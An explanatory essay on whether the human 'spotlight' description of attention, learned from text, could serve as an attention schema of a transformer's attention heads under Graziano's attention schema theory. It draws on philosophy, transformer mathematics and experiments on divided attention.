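# Whether a human spotlight model of attention can serve as a schema of transformer computation

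## What are an attention schema, a spotlight description and transformer attention?

Attention schema theory (AST) is a theory of consciousness that the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed in 2011. According to the theory, the brain keeps a simplified, inaccurate model of its own attention, called an attention schema, and people claim to be aware of things because of what this model contains. Attention here means selecting some signals to have more effect on later processing than others. This definition fits what happens in a brain when one voice stands out at a noisy party, and it also fits an operation in the transformer, the type of neural network that current language models use.

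Language models learn from human writing, which often describes attention as a single spotlight that someone points at one thing after another. A transformer makes many selections in parallel. When a language model has learned the spotlight description, it is unclear whether that description could serve as a poorly matched schema of the transformer's own attention or whether it is a model of something else, such as the attention of the people who wrote the text.

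### Attention schema theory

The attention schema takes its name from the body schema, the brain's automatic model of the body's shape, position and movement. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) starts with the brain's model of the arm. People with their eyes closed can correctly report whether an arm is hanging down or up in the air. They rely on a model that the brain largely generates itself, though it depends partly on sensation from the arm. If the model lingers after an amputation, the patient has a phantom limb. The model includes the arm's joints, its shape and inertia, and where a given command will move it. It leaves out the shapes of the bones and the proteins that make muscle contract, because the brain can control an arm without that information.

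Graziano describes four steps that lead from a real arm to a sentence about it, using a different verb for each step. He then applies the same steps to attention.

| Step | Arm | Attention | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A real thing or process | the arm | the selection of some signals over others | "really" has |
| 2. An automatic model of it | the arm schema | the attention schema | "intuits" |
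| 3. Higher cognition, such as working memory | the thought that the arm is raised | the thought of being aware of an apple | "thinks" |
| 4. Speech | "My arm is up in the air" | "I am aware of the apple" | "says" |

Detail drains away at every step. The arm schema is poorer than the arm, and the sentence is poorer than the schema.

Step 2 is automatic. People don't decide to build an arm schema or learn one from their culture. Graziano contrasts the arm with the pattern of blood flow in the brain, which is just as real but which the brain isn't known to model. People can't introspect on that pattern, but they can read about it and then think and talk about it. So a person can have steps 3 and 4 for a process in their own head without step 2. This possibility matters for a system that learned everything it can say about attention from text.

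Graziano expects the brain to model its own attention because of a principle from control engineering, that a system should have a model of whatever it has to control. When a person attends to an apple, this schema would hold information about the attention itself: how fast it is moving, how wide or narrow and how intense it is, whether something outside attracted it or the person directed it, and how it is likely to affect memory and action. Information about the apple would be left to the visual system.

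Graziano looks for such a schema in something that regularly changes with attention but is distinct from it and can sometimes change independently of it. His candidate is awareness. People are usually aware of what they attend to, and experiments on inattentional blindness show that they can miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. Awareness as people describe it also resembles attention with the neurons and competing signals left out. They describe an immaterial grasp of an object that lets a person understand it and react to it. In the sentence "I am aware of X", the attention schema supplies the "am aware of", while other models supply the "I" and the "X". Graziano calls awareness a caricature of attention, meaning a simplified and distorted depiction of something real that serves a purpose.

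Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, also argues that step 2 is necessary because people can only report what their neural networks encode. Even if the brain gave off an ethereal feeling of experience, the feeling would have to change the firing of particular neurons in the right pattern before anyone could mention it, and nobody has discovered a neuron with a receptor for feelings. Claims of awareness must therefore come from encoded information that depicts awareness. This argument alone does not show that attention is what the information depicts. Graziano lists six hypotheses about what step 1 is, and AST is the fifth. The others include the integration of information across the brain, a global workspace that shares information widely, and nothing at all.

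AST remains one contested theory among several. In a 2020 paper, Graziano answers critics who said he had explained why a machine would say it is conscious but not how a brain is conscious. Others asked why the schema should be of attention when the brain might equally model its memory or decisions. A more recent survey, *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, groups AST with several rival theories and objects that none of their proponents gives a solid rationale for how a neural pattern comes to appear as experience. These objections mostly concern the link between the schema and consciousness, so someone could accept all of them and still think that brains model their own attention. Whether a language model has a schema of its attention is likewise a separate question from whether it is aware of anything.

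One of the disputes is relevant to networks that learn from text. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that humans need an attention schema and dogs do not. Graziano replied that any animal able to direct its own attention must have one, so most mammals and birds probably do. He thinks people's beliefs about their minds, including the myths, are often cultural elaborations of a built-in model. Training text gives a language model the elaborations but not the built-in model.

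### The spotlight description

By the 1980s, psychologists commonly compared attention to a spotlight. Eriksen and St. James (1986), in *Visual attention within and around the field of focal attention*, thought a zoom lens was a better comparison because the width of its focus can vary. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson (1999), in *Attention Metaphors*, matched each part of the spotlight metaphor to something mental. The light is attention, the lit area is whatever the person attends to, and the dark field around it is everything else the mind could represent. The person pointing the spotlight corresponds to what psychologists call the executive system, and the person seeing what it lights up corresponds to the awareness system. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson trace the comparison to a much older habit of talking about understanding as a kind of seeing, as in "shedding light on a topic".

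The spotlight description, with the zoom lens folded in, commits whoever uses it to five things:

- Attention has one focus at a time.
- The focus has a location: it is on this thing and off that one.
- The focus has a width, which can be broad or narrow.
- The focus moves, leaving one thing in order to reach another.
- Someone directs it, and this someone is separate from the light and from the things it falls on.

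Ordinary phrases contain these assumptions, usually unnoticed. "Turn your attention to the next page" implies a location, a movement and a person who directs the movement. "Narrow your focus" implies that focus has a width. "Undivided attention" implies that a single focus is normal or ideal.

Psychologists have disputed the first commitment. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson quote Castiello and Umiltà, who saw no theoretical reason for having only one spotlight. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson answer that several spotlights may be possible in a theory but conflict with the ordinary idea of a spotlight, which lights one place at a time. Their later paper, *Cause and Effect Theories of Attention* (2002), similarly says that the operator cannot split the beam. The ordinary idea is the relevant one for language models because everyday prose is full of it. The text-learned spotlight description is this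 ordinary idea as a language model learns it from human writing.

The five commitments overlap with what Graziano expects an attention schema to contain. Both include width and movement. The spotlight description also includes someone who directs the focus, which partly matches Graziano's account. His schema represents whether the person directed attention or something outside attracted it, while the spotlight description includes only the directing. The spotlight description therefore has roughly the right kind of content for an attention schema, but it is much less clear whose attention it could be a schema of.

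### Attention in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a network for translating between languages. Nearly all language models now use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one version of it as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes today's reasoning models and agents as built on the same architecture.

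A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. "Bank" has the same starting vector whether the text is about rivers or money. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that read from this stream and add to it. The attention heads copy information from some token positions to others, and the multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

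An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much of the value at the second position flows to the first. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the words "A scared, winged creature". Suppose a head's query at "creature" matches the keys of adjectives. The head then adds the values from "scared" and "winged" to the residual stream at "creature", which makes the network more likely to continue with "darts" than with "debates".

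Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole calculation as one formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pairing of a query with a key. Each score is a dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The number of entries in a query or key is d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one in each row.

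It helps to work through one head by hand. Take the three tokens "muddy river bank", and look at what a head does at "bank". Let d be 64, as it was in the original transformer, and let the query at "bank" have a dot product of 16 with the key of "river", 8 with the key of "muddy" and 0 with its own key. Dividing by the square root of 64, which is 8, gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is 11.11. The weights are therefore:

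- "river": 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67
- "muddy": 2.72 / 11.11 ≈ 0.24
- "bank": 1 / 11.11 ≈ 0.09

If each value were a single number, say 10 for "river", 5 for "muddy" and 0 for "bank", the head's result would be 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.09 × 0, or about 7.9. In a real network the values are vectors, and the same three weights apply to every entry. The head then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream at "bank", which now contains some information about rivers.

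Without the division by √d, the raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give "river" more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. With it, selection is a matter of degree, and even the token with a score of 0 gets 9 per cent. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors tend to give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores would leave training with almost no gradient to learn from, so they scaled them down. Only tokens that come later in the text get a weight of exactly zero, because language models set their scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

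The description so far covers one head at one position. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer and six layers in each of its two stacks. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over everything it draws on, whereas several can take different kinds of information from different places. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and that the layer adds their outputs.

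### The two possible answers

A transformer clearly has something at step 1 of Graziano's chain. Its attention weights give some signals more effect on later processing than others, which is enough to meet the broad definition of attention. A language model can also produce the kind of statement that belongs at step 4, such as that it is "focusing on" a user's question. It is an open question what, if anything, the model has at steps 2 and 3.

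The spotlight description that a language model learns from text may work as a crude schema of the transformer. It would then be a caricature of what the attention heads do, much as the arm schema is a caricature of an arm, and some state inside the network would have to change as the attention weights change. Alternatively, the description may be a model of something else, most plausibly human attention. The people who wrote the training text were at step 4 of their own chains, which began with attention in their own brains, and a language model learns the description from what they wrote. It would then have learned about attention roughly as people learn about blood flow in the brain by reading physiology. The description might be fairly accurate about human attention, but it would not be a model of the network.

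We can't choose between these answers on the basis of the word "attention". Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, points out that cognitive science did not directly inspire the architecture, and calls the label potentially misleading. Psychologists also disagree about what the word refers to in people. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson open their 2002 paper with William James's 1890 remark, "Everyone knows what attention is", and the psychologist Pashler's 1998 reply that no one does. But a misleading label does not prove the second answer, because the heads do select. If Vaswani and colleagues had called their operation "weighted averaging", the head at "bank" would still give "river" a weight of 0.67, and we would still have to ask whether anything in the network models that fact.

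## How inaccurate can an attention schema be under the theory?

The spotlight description fits a transformer badly, but Graziano expects every schema to be somewhat inaccurate about its target, the thing it represents. So we can't rule the description out for fitting badly until we know how much inaccuracy the theory allows. Graziano never states a single rule for this, but his papers and replies to critics contain most of one.

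### Why schemas are inaccurate

Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) write in *Toward a standard model of consciousness* that the brain's models "evolved to be efficient rather than accurate". They compare these models to a city map, which can help people find their way even though no city is flat or made of coloured lines. Colour vision also trades accuracy for efficiency. The eyes and brain compress the complicated spectrum of light reflected by an apple into a colour, which takes far less information to encode.

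The arm schema leaves out muscle attachments for the same reason. It is also sometimes wrong, and experimenters can make it represent the arm in one position while the arm is in another.

Several commentators asked Graziano why he didn't just call awareness an illusion. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *But AST really is illusionism*, argued that awareness as people describe it is only a partial model of some of the brain's processing. Graziano doesn't object to the label very strongly, but he thinks it hides what matters. Nobody says that a person with two healthy arms is under an illusion when she says "I have an arm", although her arm schema is far from perfect. He would keep the word for a temporary mismatch, such as a phantom limb. He prefers "caricature", which he defines by three properties:

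- A caricature implies a real object.
- It simplifies and distorts that object.
- Someone makes it for a reason, and it usually has some use.

Only the second property permits inaccuracy. It lets an attention schema distort attention, much as a caricature exaggerates a particular person's features. The other two properties limit this by requiring the schema to represent some real attention and help control it.

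### Four kinds of inaccuracy

Graziano doesn't sort inaccuracies into kinds, but his examples fall into four:

| Kind | What the model does | Example from the body or senses | Example from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | leaves parts out | no muscle attachments in the arm schema | no neurons or competing signals |
| Merging | treats several things as one | one colour for a whole spectrum of light | one mental grasp for several kinds of attention |
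| Distortion | gives a wrong value | arm registered on the left when it is on the right | no awareness of a faint stimulus that has some attention |
| False addition | depicts what is not there | a phantom limb | an energy that flows out of the eyes |

Under the theory, an attention schema can omit almost any amount of detail, since awareness as people describe it leaves out all the physical workings of attention. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (2019), Graziano derives this description from a textbook account of attention by removing everything the brain doesn't need.

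In the same exercise, Graziano left out the distinction between attending to a place and attending to a feature, and the distinction between attention that something attracts and attention that a person directs. But a year later, he listed the second distinction among the things an attention schema would contain. So the theory doesn't settle exactly which distinctions a schema keeps. Presumably that depends on what the brain needs to control its attention.

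An attention schema can distort details or occasionally be wrong. If it were wrong about the current state of its target most of the time, it would no longer track that target.

Graziano and colleagues accept even false additions to the schema, including some very strange ones. They think people automatically model a mind as a fluid, energy-like substance inside the body that can flow out towards whatever the person is attending to. Work in their laboratory suggests that an implicit belief in beams from the eyes affects behaviour even in people who deny believing in them. No such substance exists, but they still consider the model a cartoonish account of something real, the working of an attentive brain.

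Under AST, an attention schema cannot consist entirely of false additions. Graziano (2024) discusses this possibility as a separate hypothesis, which he calls hard illusionism, in which people have a model of consciousness that corresponds to nothing real.

In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, Graziano imagines a machine that depicts its own attention as a moray eel darting around the world, perhaps because it already needed a depiction of eels for some other purpose and reused it to monitor its attention. If someone connected this model to a perfect speech engine, the machine would claim that there was an eel outside it, but it would not claim to be conscious. Graziano still describes the eel, though false, as part of a model of attention, and a richer model than a bare record of where attention is pointing.

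A language model learns the spotlight description because it helps predict what people write. In principle, the network could then reuse the description to monitor its own attention, as Graziano's machine reuses the eel. The description's odd content and its origin in human writing would not rule this out. But Graziano stipulates that his machine uses the eel for monitoring, whereas we would need evidence that a language model uses the spotlight description this way.

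### How to find out what a model is about

In the 2024 paper, Graziano compares the problem to a photograph of a house that has gone through too many photocopiers. It would be silly to infer from the smudged copy that somewhere there is a flat house, three inches tall, with blurry edges. The sensible thing is to look for the building in the original photograph. For awareness, he proposes looking for something that passes three tests:

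1. It can physically affect the activity of the network. Otherwise the network would have no way to detect it and build a model of it.
2. It resembles the description in outline, though it will have physical details that the description lacks.
3. It covaries with the description, which means that it changes when the description changes, almost all of the time.

He explains the tests with an invented dialogue. Bob closes his eyes and reports that he has a trunk and some appendages. When a scientist asks him to pick one, Bob describes an appendage on his right shoulder, about a metre long, with a joint in the middle and little sticks at the end. Bob says it is down at his side, and then that it is up in the air. The scientist measures Bob's right arm, watches it move and concludes that Bob's brain contains a model of it.

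A second scientist is sceptical. A real arm has muscles, blood vessels and bones, and Bob can't report any of them by introspection. In the laboratory, the sceptic can get Bob to report that his arm is to the left when it is to the right. If Bob lost the arm, he would probably still feel it. The sceptic suggests that the model may be of a leg, or of "somebody else's arm". A third, more mystical scholar proposes that Bob has an invisible ghost arm, which usually moves with the real one and survives amputation.

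Graziano answers that the real arm has the joint and the hand that Bob describes, and that the model tracks the arm's movements about 98 per cent of the time. The leg doesn't look like the thing Bob describes, and it doesn't move when Bob says that thing is moving.

This answer deals with the leg, but Graziano doesn't separately address somebody else's arm. Resemblance, which is half of his answer, can't tell Bob's arm from a stranger's, because both have a joint in the middle and a hand at the end. Covariation can, because when Bob says that his arm is up, his own arm is nearly always up, while the stranger's could be in any position.

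Human attention is to a language model what the stranger's arm is to Bob. It may well fit the spotlight description better than the attention heads do, but that alone wouldn't make it the target, just as Bob's schema wouldn't become a model of the stranger's arm if that arm happened to match it more closely. The first test doesn't cleanly separate the two candidates either, because both have affected the network. The attention heads affect its activity at every token, while human attention has affected it only through the text that people wrote and the training that followed. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on the third test.

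The figure of 98 per cent illustrates that test but doesn't set a threshold for it. A schema can also agree with its object most of the time without covarying with it. Suppose Bob keeps his arm at his side on 98 out of 100 occasions, and his arm schema is broken and always registers "down". The schema is right 98 per cent of the time, but it carries no information about the arm's movements, because it also registers "down" on the two occasions when the arm moves. Similarly, a language model could output "I am focusing on your question" to every user and often be right, even if no state inside it tracked where its attention went.

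### Automatic models and book knowledge

Accuracy is not enough to make something a schema, as Graziano's example of blood flow in the brain shows. A physiologist may know a lot about this blood flow, probably in much finer detail than her arm schema depicts her arm. But she can't close her eyes and report what the blood in her own head is doing now, so her knowledge isn't a schema.

In the 2019 paper, Graziano calls the physiologist's kind of knowledge superficial and the schema's kind model-based. He imagines a girl who crawls on all fours, barks and announces "I'm a puppy!" Her brain must contain that proposition, or she couldn't say it. But her body schema depicts a human body, she can see her human hands, and she remembers eating breakfast with a spoon. Graziano then imagines altering her body schema, her vision and her memories until they all fit a puppy. She would say the same sentence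 but now take it as the literal truth, because her deeper models would support it. Someone might point out that puppies don't understand English, and if she were clever she might follow the argument, but it would conflict with everything in those models.

The deeper models differ in being automatic. Like the arm schema, they run continuously, and people neither choose them nor learn them from their culture. A trained network can have some of these features without the others. Training sets all of a transformer's weights, and the training text is a product of human culture, but a network might still learn from this text to keep some internal state that updates at every token, whatever the topic.

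A strict reading of the condition that a schema must not be culturally learned would disqualify the spotlight description, which is learned from text. That reading seems too strict, because the theory needs a schema to help control attention, and a model can do this wherever it came from. The eel example also supports a looser reading, since Graziano doesn't object to the machine having acquired the eel for another purpose. On the looser reading, the description would still have to run continuously and track attention without prompting, not just be available when a user asks about attention.

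Learning from text also weakens one of Graziano's arguments. When he considers hard illusionism, he allows that Bob might have picked up a false model of consciousness from the people around him. He thinks this is unlikely because evolution would hardly have shaped brains to waste energy modelling things that don't exist, and because nearly all humans seem to have a similar model, whatever their culture. Neither reason applies to a language model. Training rewards it for predicting what people write about awareness and attention, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to their words, so it would be unsurprising if it learned an elaborate model of something it doesn't have.

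Graziano also imagines a machine with no attention and no attention schema, whose self-model nevertheless depicts a subtle, nonphysical essence. If this machine were connected to the speech engine, it would claim to be conscious. So a claim of awareness doesn't show that a system has an attention schema.

Graziano discusses language models in *Michael Graziano*, a podcast interview from PRISM (the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines) that was online by March 2026. In PRISM's wording, his view is that current language models have some of the necessary components, especially conceptual representations, but lack "stable, automatic self-models". In his chain from a real thing to a sentence about it, they would have something at step 3, where people think about awareness, but not the automatic model at step 2. This view concerns current language models and doesn't rule out a transformer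 having such a model. Researchers have deliberately built attention schemas into other artificial networks.

### Philosophers' objections

The philosopher David Chalmers (2018) doubts that an attention schema's omissions can explain as much as Graziano wants them to. He is discussing the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think consciousness is so hard to explain. One popular answer is that introspection doesn't reveal the brain's physical workings, so consciousness seems nonphysical. Chalmers replies that failing to depict something as physical is different from depicting it as nonphysical. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Armstrong, a sheet covers a woman's head and she seems to be headless. But this illusion is unusual, since nobody sees a headless body when one person's head hides another's in a crowd. Chalmers likewise might have no idea how his computer works,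 but its processes don't strike him as ethereal. He complains that Graziano never really explains why an attention schema would depict awareness as ethereal.

Another philosopher, François Kammerer, asked Graziano much the same question, and Graziano answered it in the 2019 paper by comparing awareness to touch. When someone taps you on the shoulder, your brain models the location, pressure and duration of the tap, but nothing about taste. You don't conclude that the tap has an undiscovered taste, because taste is irrelevant to touch. Graziano suggests that physical properties such as weight and hardness are likewise irrelevant to awareness.

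The comparison shows that a gap in a model needn't feel like an unanswered question, but it doesn't explain another of Chalmers's examples. When people introspect on a belief, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, they don't detect any neurons either, yet beliefs don't seem mysterious in the way that experiences do. If omission were the whole explanation, both should seem equally mysterious.

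Chalmers's distinction also applies to the spotlight. A model can leave out how many selections are happening, or it can depict exactly one focus. Graziano allows a schema to omit details, but that covers only the first kind of model. To defend the second as a schema of a transformer, someone would have to show that it merges many selections in a way that still tracks them, or that it adds a single focus to a model that otherwise works.

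Chalmers also thinks Graziano may have chosen the wrong target. People find the idea of unconscious perception surprising at first, which suggests to Chalmers that their model of awareness is a model of all perception, attended or not. More generally, he would call consciousness a model of representation. The philosopher Metzinger similarly argues that people use "intentionality schemata", which depict a whole organism as directed at an object, an abstract content or a goal. Graziano replies to Chalmers that reports of experience vary with attention, not with everything the brain represents. Likewise, an arm schema tracks one arm, so it is not a general schema of moving objects. This is the right kind of reply under Graziano's own tests, since many things in a brain resemble awareness in outline, and covariation is supposed to distinguish between them.

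Keith Frankish, a leading defender of the view that consciousness is an illusion, thinks AST has the right aim but is incomplete. The blog post *The response schema* (2020) quotes his proposal. When information becomes widely available in the brain, it primes many reactions at once, in systems such as those for memory, emotion and movement. Frankish supposes that the brain compresses this pattern into a simple model with a few dimensions, such as approach versus retreat. In pain, the model would represent a complex set of strong aversive reactions as a single "ineffable awfulness". Graziano calls the idea excellent and replies that AST explains only what all experiences have in common, much as someone might explain a car's spark plugs without denying that it needs the rest of the engine.

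In his answer, Graziano concedes that simplified attention doesn't supply the whole content of awareness. Frankish's proposal is more relevant to the spotlight as an example of merging. He speculates that a model could represent many parallel reactions as one quality. If so, a model might also represent many parallel selections as one focus, provided that the focus changes with them.

### What would count as a failure

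The theory allows an attention schema to omit, merge and distort details, so it may seem that no description could fail as a schema. Agreement between a schema and its target supports the theory, and Graziano also counts some mismatch as evidence for it, since he expects the two to differ now and then.

The theory allows awareness and attention to disagree occasionally, but not often. According to Graziano's 2019 paper, experimenters had found attention without awareness, mostly in people with brain damage or with stimuli degraded until barely detectable, but nobody had convincingly shown awareness without attention. If people were routinely aware of things that received no attention at all, awareness and attention would no longer vary together, and Graziano would lose his main reason for calling awareness a model of attention.

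Resemblance is much easier to achieve. Graziano never says how rough an outline may be, and the eel has little in common with attention except that it darts about. Almost any description of something that picks out some items over others would resemble both human and transformer attention to that extent. Listing similarities or mismatches between the spotlight and the transformer therefore can't settle whether the spotlight is a schema of the transformer's computation.

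Covariation is a serious test only if researchers can measure attention without relying on reports of awareness. An objection by the philosopher David Rosenthal (2020), in *Competing models of consciousness*, shows why. People remain conscious of things far out in their peripheral vision, he argues, though in little detail, and this information is rarely available to the rest of the brain. He is criticizing theories that equate consciousness with wide availability, but his objection also threatens the link between awareness and attention. Graziano replies that attention can be directed away from where the eyes point. Someone who stares at one object and is aware of another to the side has probably moved some attention to the second. Without any attention, the second object would probably drop out of awareness, unless it jumped or flickered.

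Experiments on inattentional blindness support this reply. But if a researcher infers from a person's awareness of an object that the person must have given it some attention, awareness and attention will covary by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Rosenthal also objects that the selective processing Graziano treats as the real basis of consciousness isn't any kind of consciousness, because all of it can happen unconsciously. Graziano replies with another house analogy, in which someone lives in a house for a lifetime with a picture of it on the living room wall and never notices that the picture shows the house. He used the word "consciousness" for both the processing and the brain's picture of it to highlight the connection between them. Rosenthal may be right that the label is misleading, but AST only needs the schema to have a target that researchers can identify and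 measure separately, whether or not that target is conscious. This is easier in a transformer than in a brain, because an experimenter can record every head's attention weights without relying on the model's reports.

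## How well does the spotlight description fit human attention?

The spotlight description doesn't fit human attention closely either. People can direct their attention to a place and widen or narrow it, but they also seem able to attend to several separate places, and some kinds of selection don't involve location. If a schema had to describe its target accurately, the spotlight description would fail even as a schema of human attention.

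### From James to the zoom lens

In 1890, William James defined attention as the mind "taking possession" of one out of several possible objects or trains of thought. This definition has a single focus, like a spotlight, though its main image is grasping rather than light. James thought a person could not easily attend to more than one thing at once unless the activities were very habitual, in which case two or three could go on "without very much oscillation of the attention". Psychologists still disagree about whether attention divides in such cases or just moves back and forth.

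In 1980, Michael Posner and his colleagues published experiments that made the spotlight measurable. A participant keeps looking at the centre of a screen while an arrow points left or right. Shortly afterwards a target appears, usually on the side the arrow indicated. People detect the target a few tens of milliseconds faster when the arrow is correct than when the cue is uninformative, and they are slower when the arrow is wrong. Their eyes haven't moved, so eye movements can't explain the difference. Posner, Snyder and Davidson compared attention to a spotlight that makes detection more efficient within its beam. They also tested whether attention could be split by telling participants which position was most likely and which was second most likely. Detection was faster at the second position only if it was next to the first.

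Eriksen and St. James then varied the width of the focus of attention. They showed people rings of letters and marked one or several neighbouring positions where the target might be. Responses slowed as the number of marked positions grew, as they would if attention were a lens that lost power as it widened.

These results support three of the spotlight description's five commitments: that attention has a location, a width and, at least in Posner's displays, one focus. But ordinary language influenced psychologists' choice of the spotlight metaphor, and Fernandez-Duque and Johnson argue that the metaphor in turn shaped the questions researchers asked. If attention is a spotlight, it makes sense to ask how fast it travels, and in 1983 Yehoshua Tsal estimated about eight milliseconds per degree of visual angle. Other researchers found that the time attention took to shift didn't depend on the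 distance. If attention fades at one place while it builds up at another, nothing travels between them, so there is no speed to measure.

### Evidence for more than one focus

If attention works like a single zoom lens, it can widen to cover two separate places, but it must then also cover the gap between them. Experimenters can therefore look for a divided focus by testing whether people also attend to the gap.

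In 2000, Edward Awh and Harold Pashler briefly showed people a five-by-five grid of letters with two digits hidden in it and asked them to report the digits. Two cues marked the digits' likely places and were right 80 per cent of the time. When the cues were wrong, a digit could appear between the marked places. People were much less accurate there than at the marked places, although a single spotlight widened to cover both places should have helped them at least as much in the middle.

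Matthias Müller and colleagues measured brain activity in a similar situation in 2003. They put four flickering patches in a row, each at its own rate, so that they could pick out the electrical response to each patch in scalp recordings. Participants attended to two patches for several seconds and had to notice when a target symbol appeared on both at once. When an ignored patch lay between the two attended ones, the responses to the attended patches grew but the response to the ignored patch did not. McMains and Somers found a matching pattern with brain scans in 2004. When people attended to two separate streams of characters, activity rose in the two corresponding parts of the visual cortex but not in the part between them.

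In 1988, Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested whether a single focus of attention could explain how people track several moving objects. Participants watched ten identical objects move at random and tried to keep track of up to five of them. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that a single focus, visiting the targets in turn to update their positions, would be at most about 40 per cent accurate, even on assumptions generous to it. Participants were 87 per cent accurate. George Alvarez and Patrick Cavanagh later found that people could track about twice as many targets when these were divided between the left and right halves of their view as when they were all in one half. This suggests that each half of the brain has some tracking capacity of its own, which is hard to reconcile with a single beam.

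Attention to features fits the spotlight description even less well. In 1999, Stefan Treue and Julio Martínez-Trujillo recorded from neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, each of which responds to movement within a small part of the view. The monkey was attending to moving dots elsewhere. The neurons responded about 13 per cent more strongly when the attended dots moved in their preferred direction than when the dots moved in the opposite one. Attention to a direction of movement thus affected processing in places the monkey was ignoring, whereas a spotlight lights up only one area.

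The fifth commitment, that someone separate from the light directs it, conflicts with Robert Desimone and John Duncan's 1995 theory of biased competition. Some of the evidence is that when two objects are within the area a neuron responds to and a monkey attends to one, the neuron responds almost as if the other weren't there. Desimone and Duncan concluded that objects compete for the neuron's response, and that goals or how conspicuous the objects are can influence which one wins. Similar competitions happen in many parts of the brain at once. On this theory, attention is the outcome of the competition rather than its cause, and goals influence that outcome without a separate agent directing attention.

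### One focus that alternates

Some researchers think apparent splitting is one focus switching quickly between places. Brain scans can't rule this out on their own, because they average activity over seconds. A focus that jumped back and forth between two places without lingering in the gap would produce much the same pattern as two steady ones.

In 2007, Rufin VanRullen, Thomas Carlson and Cavanagh tested whether attention covers several targets continuously or samples them in turn. They measured how detection of one target improves as it stays visible for longer, then used this curve to predict performance with several targets under each possibility. Sampling in turn fitted the results better, at a rate of about seven items per second, and seemed to continue even when there was only one target. In 2012, Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries used a flash at one of two places to reset attention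 and then tested both places at closely spaced moments. Accuracy at each place rose and fell about four times a second, and was highest at one place when it was lowest at the other.

Alternation may also explain some of the tracking results. In 2013, Alex Holcombe and Wei-Ying Chen had people follow objects moving in a circle. People could follow one target until objects were passing any given point about seven times a second. With three targets, the limit fell below three times a second, roughly what we would expect if one focus visited them in turn. Pylyshyn and Storm's figure of 40 per cent, by contrast, depends on assumptions about how long attention takes to get from one object to the next.

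The evidence for alternation is disputed as well. Geoffrey Brookshire argued in 2022 that the usual statistical test for these rhythms also gives positive results for fluctuations with no regular rhythm. When he reanalysed published data with tests that account for this, he found no reliable rhythm. Bert Jans, Judith Peters and Peter De Weerd had earlier concluded in a review that the evidence for divided attention was inconclusive too, because few experiments had excluded every single-focus explanation.

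So the first commitment may be true of human attention over a tenth of a second and false over a second. Even then, the ordinary spotlight description would be wrong about what happens, because someone who says "I was watching both doors" isn't reporting a focus that jumped between them several times a second. Alternation also doesn't explain attention to features, because the enhancement reaches places the monkey had no reason to attend to.

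### Is attention one thing?

Some psychologists question whether "attention" names a single process. In *No one knows what attention is* (2019), Bernhard Hommel and colleagues complain that psychologists use the word both for what they want to explain, such as people's ability to ignore distractions, and for its supposed explanation. They would rather study how brains select actions and information without assuming that one faculty does all of it.

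In *Visual attention in crisis* (2024), Ruth Rosenholtz argues that researchers have attributed effects of peripheral vision to attention. When people are slow to find an object among similar ones, the traditional explanation is that attention has to move from one object to the next. Rosenholtz points out that vision away from the centre of gaze jumbles nearby details together, so the target may be hard to tell apart from its neighbours until the person looks close to it. She suggests that some of the limits that peripheral vision doesn't explain are limits on how complex a task a person can do at once, not on how many things attention can select.

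If she is right, some of the classic evidence for a moving spotlight is actually evidence about eye movements. Her argument doesn't affect Posner's basic result, in which the eyes stay still, but it suggests that the spotlight is a summary of several processes.

This is also a problem for AST, which needs attention to be something a brain could model. Graziano and colleagues agree that attention is "not monolithic" and includes visual, auditory and tactile attention, attention to places and to features, and attention to thoughts. They think the schema represents something these have in common. Signals compete at many levels of the brain, and at any moment one or a few sets of information win overall and have the most influence on memory, decisions and behaviour. The brain would gain little by modelling each mechanism separately. On this account, the schema has a fairly definite target even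 if Hommel and colleagues are right about the word "attention", but a human attention schema already merges many processes.

### What the human attention schema depicts

According to Graziano and colleagues, the brain models attention as "a single, diffuse thing" that has a large effect on behaviour. This resembles a spotlight but is looser. A person can be intensely aware of one thing and slightly aware of another, and the target can be a sound, an emotion or a memory, which a light could not illuminate. Graziano calls what the schema depicts a "magical mental possession" of objects and ideas, which is closer to James's description of the mind grasping an object than to Posner's spotlight.

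| Commitment of the spotlight description | Human attention | The schema, on Graziano's account |
|---|---|---|
| One focus | several at once, or fast alternation | one diffuse thing, usually strongest on one item |
| A location | often, but features have none | any target, including thoughts |
| A width | yes, with a cost for widening | yes, along with intensity |
| Movement | shifts, perhaps without travel | yes, including speed |
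| Someone who directs it | competition that goals and stimuli bias | directed by the person or attracted by something |

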